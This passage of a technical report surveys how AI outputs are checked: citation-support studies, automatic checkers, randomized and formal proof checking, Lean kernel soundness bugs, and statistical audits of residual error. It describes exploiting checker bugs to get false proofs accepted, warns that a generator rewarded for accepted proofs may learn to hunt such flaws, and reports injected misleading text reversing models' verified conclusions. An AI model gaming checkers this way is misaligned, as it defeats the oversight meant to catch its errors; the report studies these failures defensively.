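| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the published shares, is closer to the hallucination rate a lawyer would have faced when given a full answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer full answers, so its answers were much less reliable.

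All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search tool, so retrieval probably helped. But they misstated real cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about loan collateral to *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the very case that overturned it. LexisNexis keeps its promise only in the sense that the links open real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could also keep it by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, even when that case is irrelevant.

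Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the tool omitted the citation but kept the false claim, which made the error harder to find.

Length also affects these rates, because one false claim makes a whole answer count as hallucinated. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 has a 37% chance. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. These products date from spring 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current tools.

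### Cited answers since 2025

Invented sources are now easier to prevent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Between 3% and 13% didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 call a link checker while answering, its share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed no invented references among 4,979 citations from a clinical search tool. Neither study tested whether the sources supported the claims.

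Studies that test whether the source supports the claim find many more failures. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave research questions to 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain.

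These figures may be too low. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it belonged to only the last one. It also compared each claim with one page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could be counted as unsupported even if the two pages together supported it.

More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models struggle to keep track of so many sources. Longer research may also produce more sentences that combine several pages, which this method would penalise.

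Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are often correct without being fully supported by the sources they cite. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for the *New York Times* with the SimpleQA questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct overviews that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even though accuracy improved. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources.

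Google replied that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. Oumi compared claims only with the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so it counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. It also graded only the answer to the question, so a "correct" overview could contain other errors.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. Of the 24,060 statements in the overviews Google returned, 20.8% were factual but had no citation, and the researchers could check about half against a cited page. They estimate that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

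They also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim.

Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher for accuracy, with a correlation of 0.01. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write from memory and add citations afterwards, or that the sources themselves may be poor. Another explanation is that missing content, which a support check can't detect, accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. Errors in the automatic grading would also weaken any correlation.

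For individual claims, however, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that those supported by the cited pages scored higher for factuality than unsupported ones. The two findings are compatible because support can make a claim more likely to be true without making the whole answer more complete. The study also found that some claims the cited pages didn't support were supported by pages the model had retrieved but not cited, so a failed citation may only mean that the model cited the wrong page.

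There is no single rate of unsupported claims. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports an audit by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for only about 11% of 98,020 claims. Agnoli and colleagues point out that Xu's team used much simpler questions and a different judge.

For the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from four assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes answers with missing context or poor sourcing, not only false ones. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%.

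Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers to the 22 questions it analysed were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A page about English rules could fully support an answer that misleads a reader in Scotland.

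### How well automatic checkers work

Automatic checkers are best at catching mismatches between references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin, Lee and colleagues of 8,050 references in cardiology reviews written by three recent models. The share of faulty references ranged from 11.5% for GPT-5.5 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely invented, while 77% had an identifying number that belonged to a different article.

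Shin and colleagues then tested a checker built on a language model on 270 references that experts had already assessed. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. Accepting only the references that passed would have cut the error rate from 23% to about 1%. But the checker was comparing identifying numbers with titles, which is much easier than judging whether an article supports a claim.

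*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports similar success on harder errors. The researchers pointed citations at the wrong papers and widened claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. The checkers caught every planted error in three repetitions. They raised no false alarms on the untouched citations but two on the untouched claims. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own.

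The health study is a more realistic test. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open model that Oumi trained to judge whether sources support a statement, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 statements. The humans found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi accepted 51 of the supported statements and three of the unsupported ones, so 5.6% of the statements it accepted lacked support. The check removed most of the unsupported statements, but also about a quarter of the supported ones. The sample is small, and the 5.6% measures only missing support, so some of the other accepted statements could still be false if their sources were wrong.

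### Claims with no source to consult

Some claims can't be confirmed by any existing document. A new theorem isn't in the literature, a private fact may not be in any record the system can read, and a predicted event hasn't happened yet. Magesh and colleagues point out that a legal question may be so new that no set of documents settles it.

A checker that must call every claim either supported or false will mishandle claims for which it finds no evidence either way. Kekatos and colleagues note that one scale used by professional fact-checkers includes the verdict "uncheckable". An automatic system needs a similar verdict so that it doesn't treat a lack of evidence as evidence against a claim, or release the claim as though it had passed.

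For a new result, the system can check the premises against sources and test the reasoning or calculations separately. It should then present the conclusion as its own and include the argument. A literature search can't prove that a result is new. Feng and colleagues solved a 1980 Erdős problem that a database listed as open, but the problem was later found to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 Chinese exam for choosing an olympiad team.

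When a claim depends on a private fact, the system can ask someone who knows it. For example, a nurse's chart may list three doses, but the patient could have taken another at home. If nobody can confirm whether the patient did, the system can state the condition: "If the patient took only the doses on the chart, the total was 45 mg." Checking the chart can support that statement, but it can't show that the patient took no more than 45 mg.

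Sources can support the data behind a prediction, such as how often similar events have happened. The system can give a probability and a date by which we will know the outcome, so that someone can score the prediction later. If a wrong answer could do serious harm before then, it may be better to withhold the prediction.

An operator who labels uncheckable claims and releases them should count them separately from claims that passed. Otherwise the residual error of the source check will include claims that the system lacked the evidence to check.

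## Guarantees that hold for every accepted output

Source checks and language-model judges accept some wrong answers. For some tasks, a sound checker can accept far fewer, because a mathematical proof limits its errors on every question, even when the generator is built to deceive it. But someone first has to state the task exactly, and in practice many of the remaining errors are in that statement.

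### Checking a product of matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a generator claims that the product of A and B is C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks this claim without repeating the work:

1. Wait until the generator has committed to C.
2. Choose a column r of random 0s and 1s, as if by flipping a fair coin for each entry.
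3. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
4. Multiply C by r.
5. Accept if the two results are equal, and reject otherwise.

One round takes about three million multiplications. If C is right, the results always match, so the test accepts every right answer.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the generator makes one mistake and gives the second row as (10, 13). There are four possible choices of r:

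| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accepts the wrong product |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Accepts the wrong product |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Rejects it |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Rejects it |

At least half of the choices of r expose a mistake in C. If an entry of C is wrong, switching the entry of r for its column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the mistake, whatever the rest of r is. The difference can't be zero both before and after the switch, so at least one of the two choices exposes the mistake. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) states Freivalds' bound as a probability of at most one half that a wrong product passes one round.

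After 20 rounds with independent choices of r, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of computing the product. We can multiply the probabilities from each round because the coin flips are independent, unlike repeated verdicts from one language model.

The guarantee holds however bad or hostile the generator is, provided it has no access to r in advance. If it had access and r were (1, 0), it could submit the wrong product in the example and pass the check.

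The one-in-a-million figure limits the chance that the check accepts a wrong product. The share of accepted products that are wrong also depends on how often the generator is right. If 20% of the claimed products are right, at most about four in every million accepted products are wrong. That share could be as high as half if only one claimed product in a million is right, but ten more rounds would bring it below 0.1%.

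Language models do much of their computing by multiplying matrices, so the test can also check that another machine ran a model correctly. *Maverick* (2026) uses it this way, but draws the random entries from a large finite number system instead of from 0 and 1, so the chance of missing an error in one round is at most one divided by the size of that system. This check establishes only that the machine did the model's arithmetic correctly, so an output that passes can still contain a wrong drug limit.

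### Checking a program by questioning it

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such tests, called program checking. The checker takes one input and the program's answer to it, and may also run the program on other inputs. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives the two conditions it must meet:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer.
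- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with very high probability.

If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject the output. It doesn't have to establish that the whole program is correct, which is usually much harder.

A classic example is checking whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. Suppose a program says that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If the networks are different, a correct program answers yes whenever the checker picked G and no whenever it picked H. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the expected answer. After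 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong answer of "different" passes is again below one in a million.

Here the program helps check its own answer, as a language model does in a self-check, but the checker, not the program, decides whether to accept the answer. The checker chooses questions that a wrong program can't reliably answer and applies a fixed rule to the replies.

Some problems seem to have no checker of this kind. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) mentions one such problem, a very hard one in logic, although a checker can still test answers to it with help from a more powerful source of proofs.

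### Models that prove their answers

A language model could supply such proofs itself. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to give an answer and then prove to a checker that the answer is right. In this interactive proof, the checker may send the model several rounds of questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. People write the checker by hand and prove two facts about it. Completeness means that some prover can always get the checker to accept the right answer. Soundness means that, for any question, no prover, however powerful, can get it to accept a wrong answer with probability above a stated limit, s.

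Soundness is a property of the checker and holds on every input, whereas the model's success rate is an average over inputs. Amit and colleagues call a model "β-Self-Proving" if, with probability at least β, the checker accepts its answer to a question drawn from a stated population. On the remaining questions, the model may be wrong, or right but unable to prove it. If the questions come from a different population, the model may succeed less often, but the limit on how often the checker accepts a wrong answer stays the same.

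One test of the idea used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and a proof consists of two numbers, 4 and −5. A checker can confirm that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of that equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. No proof exists for a wrong answer. For 9, for example, the checker would need multiples of 252 and 198 that add up to 9, but any such sum is a multiple of 18. The soundness limit s is therefore zero.

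Amit and colleagues trained the model in several ways. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce examples of right answers followed by proofs that the checker accepted. A conventional algorithm can sometimes produce these examples. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes the ones that the checker accepts more likely. This method needs no examples, but a model that never produces an accepted proof has nothing to learn from, so the researchers started with transcript learning. Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples. The system removes such steps from the model's output before sending the proof to the checker.

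The model had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the numbers went up to 10,000. The last column of the table follows from the other two because every accepted answer is right.

| Training | Answers that were right | Answers that were right and proved | Right answers lost for lack of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
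| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

On 1,000 questions, the ordinary model would give about 998 right answers and two wrong ones, with no indication of which were wrong. The best self-proving model would release 960 answers, all of them right, and withhold 40, including 26 right ones.

Training with verifier feedback took four million rounds, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The annotated models proved answers for a larger share of number pairs than they could have by using only as many steps as their examples showed.

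Developers now widely train large models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a method related to verifier feedback. But a sound checker guarantees only the answers it accepts at runtime, so using one only in training doesn't guarantee the model's later answers.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but conventional software already computes greatest common divisors perfectly. Each new task would also need its own checker and, with present methods, a separately trained model. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the problem must be exactly defined, and a question about what a refund policy means often isn't. The theory also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)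 considers the case where the checker is a person, who may make them.

### What proof checkers and solvers guarantee

A proof checker such as Lean applies far more widely, because it can test proofs in almost any area of mathematics. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language. Lean translates both into a simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step obeys the rules of Lean's logic. As *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, we can trust an accepted proof if the kernel is correct, however the proof was produced. A model can therefore try thousands of bad proofs without weakening the guarantee.

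The kernel establishes that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. Most proofs use only three standard axioms, and Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The list is worth checking because it can show that a proof relies on more than the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short bogus proof of the theorem. The list for this proof had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof also relied on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

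We also have to trust the logic itself. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that how much we have to trust it depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that certain equations have no solutions in positive whole numbers. If the theorem were false despite having a proof in Lean, there would be a solution, and Lean could confirm it by calculation. Lean's logic would then contradict itself. So for a theorem of this form, a proof is enough if the logic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Other theorems require the stronger assumption that whatever the logic proves is true.

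If a constraint solver finds values that satisfy its formulas, anyone can check them by substitution. In the park question, for example, a calculator can confirm that the visitor who buys 15 credits pays $35.34. If the solver reports that no such values exist, there is nothing to substitute, but many solvers can output a proof, called a certificate, that a separate, simpler program can check. The user then has to trust only that program, not the solver.

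### When the checker has a bug

These guarantees depend on the checking program being correct, and in 2026 people found several bugs in Lean's kernel, often with help from AI. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July using GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a hostile program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted. It did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

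A second bug, fixed six days later, was more serious because it worked even under that procedure. Ramana Kumar used it to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced this to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. The Lean team released a fix one hour after the report. In September, the team fixed three more soundness problems found through adversarial testing with AI.

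Running a second, independently written checker helps, because two programs are unlikely to have the same bug. The independent Lean checker nanoda rejected proofs that relied on the Collatz bug. But nanoda had a different bug at the time, and Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both bugs.

A generator that is merely mistaken is very unlikely to find a flaw like these by accident. The risk is greater if its training rewards it for getting proofs accepted, since it may learn to look for such flaws. Human readers and Claude could both tell that the Collatz proof was a trick, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI review.

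One remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Keel* (2026) did this for a program that tests certificates inside the Linux operating system. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, but Lean checked every one, so nobody has to trust either model. Anyone relying on Keel still has to trust Lean and a formal model of the C programming language.

Even when a checker is perfect, a bug in the code around it can let wrong outputs through. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a system that ran a proof-checking program and searched its output for the word "VERIFIED". The program printed "NOT VERIFIED" when a proof failed, which also matched the search, so the system reported every proof as a success. The researchers recommend a permanent test with an input that must fail. Damaging a single line of a proof didn't always make it fail, because the program could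 sometimes complete the argument without that line. A reliable test is a "proof" that a formula has no solution when it does have one, since no valid proof of that can exist.

### From the question to the formal statement

Even if the checker and the code around it work, the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the question someone meant to ask. Sometimes the difference comes from a definition. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem about natural numbers. A model that used this subtraction to formalise a question about a bank balance could prove that the account was never overdrawn, even if withdrawals exceeded deposits.

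Erdős problem 75 shows how hard the difference can be to see. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to the problem as the database listed it. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues learned that Erdős had intended a different problem. The database had accurately copied the problem from one of Erdős's papers, where he had worded it wrongly.

A formal proof would not have revealed this error, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the flawed version. Comparing the database with its source would not have revealed it either, since the two matched. Finding it took people who knew the subject well enough to recognise that Erdős must have meant something else.

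Most of Aletheia's 50 technically correct but unintended solutions arose because the system hadn't received the conventions explained on the database's website. Without them, it often used another accepted meaning of a technical term. Formalising the problem would have forced someone to choose a meaning, but they could still have chosen the wrong one.

Language models can now write formal statements quickly, and the usual automatic test is whether a statement compiles, meaning it is valid in the formal language. A statement that compiles can still express the wrong claim. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model that was strong at the time formalised only 38 of 150 statements perfectly. It also cites work that found that rewording a statement without changing its meaning could change whether the formal version was right.

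### Formalisation that errs on the safe side

A formal version of a rule doesn't always have to match the intended meaning exactly. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, November 2026) proposes a method that aims only to make any mismatch harmless. If a system enforces the rule, the formal version may be stricter than intended, because everything it permits is also allowed by the intended rule. It may be weaker than intended when the rule is used as an assumption, since it is still true whenever the intended rule is.

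Their example is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might suggest several formal versions:

- Each request must use mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates, and must carry a signed token that authorises payments.
- Each request must use mutual TLS.
- Each request must include some valid credentials.

A solver sorts the versions from strictest to weakest. In this example, any request that meets the first rule also meets the second, and any that meets the second also meets the third. To find a rule to enforce, the method starts with a strict version that guarantees the requirement and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, it prompts a language model to judge whether the additional requests the weaker rule would allow still satisfy the requirement.

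Suppose the service handles card payments, and the industry requires proof of authorisation for each one. Moving from the first rule to the second would let in requests without a payment token, so the language model should answer no and the method should keep the first rule. If the model wrongly answers no at some step, the final rule is stricter than necessary but still safe. Only a wrong yes can let through a request that violates the requirement.

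Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen rule is safe if every yes from the language model is correct, however poor the suggested versions are. They also checked the proofs in Lean. But nobody can prove that a language model's judgments about ordinary text are always correct, so in practice the strength of the guarantee depends on how often those judgments are wrong.

Experts reviewed the choices for 20 security requirements from AWS, where the work took place, and found all 20 safe. Choosing the most common suggested version was unsafe in 25% of cases, and having a model pick the most consistent one was unsafe in 10%. When the same language model judged each version as a whole, 25% of the choices were unsafe, and in another 30% of cases it rejected every version. Asking about one small difference at a time therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

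Twenty cases are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. A method that was unsafe 10% of the time would still be safe in all 20 cases about 12% of the time. For another 152 requirements, a language model flagged suspicious choices, and people inspected those and confirmed that three were unsafe. The true number may be higher because nobody inspected the choices the model didn't flag.

The method can also find the strongest rule that the requirement definitely implies. Cases that fall between the two rules remain unsettled. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about refunds could say yes to a customer who meets a rule at least as strict as the real policy, and no to one who fails a rule at least as lenient as the real policy. For anyone in between, it could abstain or ask a question. If it used a single formal policy that was too strict, every yes would be safe, but some refusals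 would be wrong.

### From the verdict back to an answer

Errors can also enter after the solver finishes, if a language model explains the result to the user. Huang and Deng call this the narration gap. A certificate shows that the solver's verdict is right for the formula, but not that the model reports the verdict correctly.

Five open-weight models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, received small logic formulas along with separately checked verdicts and had to report whether each formula had a solution. With neutral prompts, the only errors were four reversed conclusions in 240 trials, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

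The models did much worse when the input included misleading text, as it might if the system had retrieved a document from an untrusted source. They gave the opposite of the verified conclusion in 61% of trials. Warning them to distrust such text and rely on the verdict lowered this to 14%, but text written to counter the warning raised it to 43% in one version and 22% in another.

In more than half of the failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that only compares the repeated verdict with the real one would miss these cases. To catch them, a monitor has to compare the model's final conclusion with the one that follows from the verdict.

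A system that can make this comparison can also avoid the problem by printing the conclusion it already has instead of the model's version. For the park question, ordinary code could translate "a case exists in which the visitor gets in" into "Yes, you can get in". The reported conclusion then always matches the verdict, although it can still be wrong if the formalisation was wrong. This works only when the verdict determines the answer. A model might still add an explanation, which the certificate wouldn't cover.

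The hostile text in these experiments followed a few templates, and the study tested no frontier models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The limit on what a certificate covers applies to any model.

### Advertised accuracy and proved guarantees

Suppose the solver makes no mistakes, but 3% of accepted answers rest on a wrong formalisation and the model misreports the verdict in 1%. Then at most 4% of accepted answers are wrong. A better solver can't lower this limit, because all of the error comes from formalisation and reporting.

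The AWS service that checks answers against formal policies has the same limit. Its proved guarantee covers only the solver's step, not the language models' translations of the policy and the conversation. The advertised "up to 99% accuracy" describes the whole service, including those translations.

The 5.6% residual error that An and colleagues measured fits this account. If the solver worked correctly, the wrong acceptances came from mistakes in the translations or in the labels of the test answers.

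An operator can reduce one source of these errors before the service goes live. The policy needs translating into formal rules only once, so an expert can read and correct them. Nobody had done this for the policies in that test. The service translates each conversation as it happens, so having an expert review those translations would delay every answer.

The service checks an answer the chatbot has already written, so if the application releases that answer unchanged, no model has to describe the result of the check. If the application uses a model to rewrite a rejected answer, the new text needs its own check.

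## Measuring the error that remains

Nobody can prove a limit on the mistakes language models make when they translate a policy or a conversation into formal rules, so an operator has to measure how often those mistakes lead to wrong answers. Nobody can prove a limit on the errors that source checks and language-model judges miss either, so the operator has to measure those too. Operators usually do this with an audit, in which people grade a random sample of the accepted answers.

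### Auditing accepted answers

Suppose a refund chatbot writes 10,000 answers in a month and its checker accepts 8,000 of them. An audit could go like this:

1. Decide what counts as an error. For example, is an answer wrong if it is true but leaves out the deadline for a claim?
2. Fix the number of answers to grade, say 300.
3. Draw 300 answers at random from all 8,000.
4. Have people who know the refund rules grade each answer against the full policy and the customer's records, not just the evidence the checker used.
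5. Report the number of errors, the number of answers graded and an upper limit on the error rate.

If the graders find six wrong answers, the estimated residual error is 2%, and we can be 95% confident that it is no higher than 3.9%. These figures apply to the month the sample came from, and changing or hostile inputs can make them out of date.

The sample has to be random because errors that come to light on their own are unusual. A customer who is wrongly told that she can't have a refund may believe it and never complain. The sample size has to be fixed in advance because an auditor who can stop at any time may stop after a lucky run. If the operator fixes the faults behind the six errors, it needs a fresh sample to measure the improved system.

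Measuring the remaining error requires grading the outputs, because a check can reject few of them and still miss many defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Defects across the study included items added to the cart without being ordered and orders that the agent failed to place after the customer confirmed them. The gate blocked a conversation only if the agent failed to reply or broke a fixed rule. A language-model judge also scored the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate wasn't connected to the judge's scores, so it passed all 220.

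### Grading some rejected answers too

Grading only the accepted answers measures residual error, but not the checker's true and false acceptance rates. Six errors in a sample of 300 accepted answers suggest that about 160 of all 8,000 are wrong. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted could then be anywhere from about 7% (160 of 2,160), if all 2,000 rejected answers are wrong, to 100%, if they are all right.

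To estimate the checker's false and true acceptance rates, the operator can also grade a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose 120 of 200 are wrong. Then about 1,200 of the month's 2,000 rejected answers are wrong, and the checker is discarding about 800 right ones. It accepts about 160 of 1,360 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 12%, and about 7,840 of 8,640 right answers, a true acceptance rate of 91%.

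The audit graded one in ten rejected answers but only about one in 27 accepted ones, so the rates shouldn't be calculated directly from the pooled 500 graded answers. The checker accepted six of the 126 wrong answers in that pool, which would give a false acceptance rate of 5%, but this is too low because accepted answers are underrepresented. Graders also shouldn't know which answers the checker accepted, since that could influence their verdicts.

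### The upper limit when an audit finds no errors

The 3.9% limit is a Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true error rate were 3.9%, an audit would find this few errors or fewer only 5% of the time. At any higher rate, the chance would be even smaller.

The calculation is simplest when the audit finds no errors. If a share u of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives

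upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 answers, this is close to 3/n.

| Answers graded, all right | Upper limit on residual error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs at least 299 answers with no mistakes. If one answer is wrong, the same claim requires 473 answers, and if two are wrong, it requires 628. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because extending the sample after each error gives the audit more than one chance to pass and lowers the confidence below 95%.

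The 95% means that if many auditors used this method, at least 95% of them would report a limit at or above the true error rate. Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, which has a higher upper end (19.5% for 17 answers with no errors).

### QED's 17 accepted proofs

QED is an open-source system that uses separate model calls to plan, write and check proofs of open research problems. Its checker compares the proof's claim with the original problem word by word, looks up every citation, and then examines each step. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 18 research projects proposed by mathematicians. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both generator and checker, it produced 214 candidate proofs. The checker accepted 17 of these, all of which experts upheld.

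This is a much better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, where 137 of 200 accepted answers were fundamentally flawed. But 17 results are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate. If 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, 17 correct proofs in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. At the same acceptance rate, showing that the error rate is below 1% would take roughly 3,800 candidates, and experts would have to review 299 accepted proofs and find them all correct.

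The experts read every accepted proof, so if their verdicts are right, the residual error in this batch was zero. The residual error for future proofs is uncertain.

An, Ye and colleagues call their result a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but this report calls it a residual error because the 17 are accepted proofs. Calculating the false acceptance rate requires the number of wrong candidates, and the paper gives no expert verdicts on the 197 candidates that the checker rejected. If all 197 were wrong, the checker rejected every wrong proof, and the false acceptance rate is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. Only about 8% of the candidates would then be right, so by the residual error formula, this limit is consistent with the limit on the residual error.

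The 16% limit also assumes that the 17 proofs are like independent random draws from the proofs QED will accept in future. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- **Related problems.** The paper lists 13 successful runs in the mode that plans a proof before writing it, and ten of them belong to one project on fluid flow. Proofs in the same project may share methods, so they may tend to be right or wrong together. If the 17 proofs came from the four projects solved with GPT models, and each project counted as only one result, the limit would be 53%.
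- **Choice of problems.** The mathematicians who worked with the team chose the projects. Another user's problems could be harder to check.
- **Choice of results.** The 17 come from the runs that used one model configuration. In the team's earliest attempts, a single model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and the checker accepted wrong proofs more often. The limit would be too low if the team had chosen which runs to report because of their results.
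- **The graders.** The experts knew they were reading proofs the system had produced, and most had proposed the problems themselves. The acknowledgements name outside experts for projects 11 to 18 but not for the ten on probability, so a member of the team may have graded those.

The true upper limit is probably higher than 16%, but we can't tell from the data how much higher. None of this suggests that any of the 17 proofs is wrong.

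One QED run also shows why auditors should define an error before they start. Experts working on wave equations asked for a function that satisfied certain conditions. QED found one on its first attempt, but the experts saw that it was a degenerate case and that their conditions had been too weak. They tightened the conditions, and QED solved the new version. An auditor could count the first answer as right, because it solved the stated problem, or as wrong, because it was useless to the experts. This run isn't among the 17 because it used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

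### Errors per claim and errors per answer

As with the legal research tools, a low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer. If one claim in 100 is wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of containing at least one error. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one claim in 5,000.

If errors are not independent, a 1% error rate per claim doesn't determine how many 50-claim answers contain an error. The share is 1% if all the errors fall in answers where every claim is wrong, and 50% if no answer has more than one error. An operator that cares about whole answers should therefore grade them directly instead of converting from a rate per claim.

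Counts of defects cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations, but the share of conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower than 23%, because one defect can affect many conversations and several defects can occur in the same one.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

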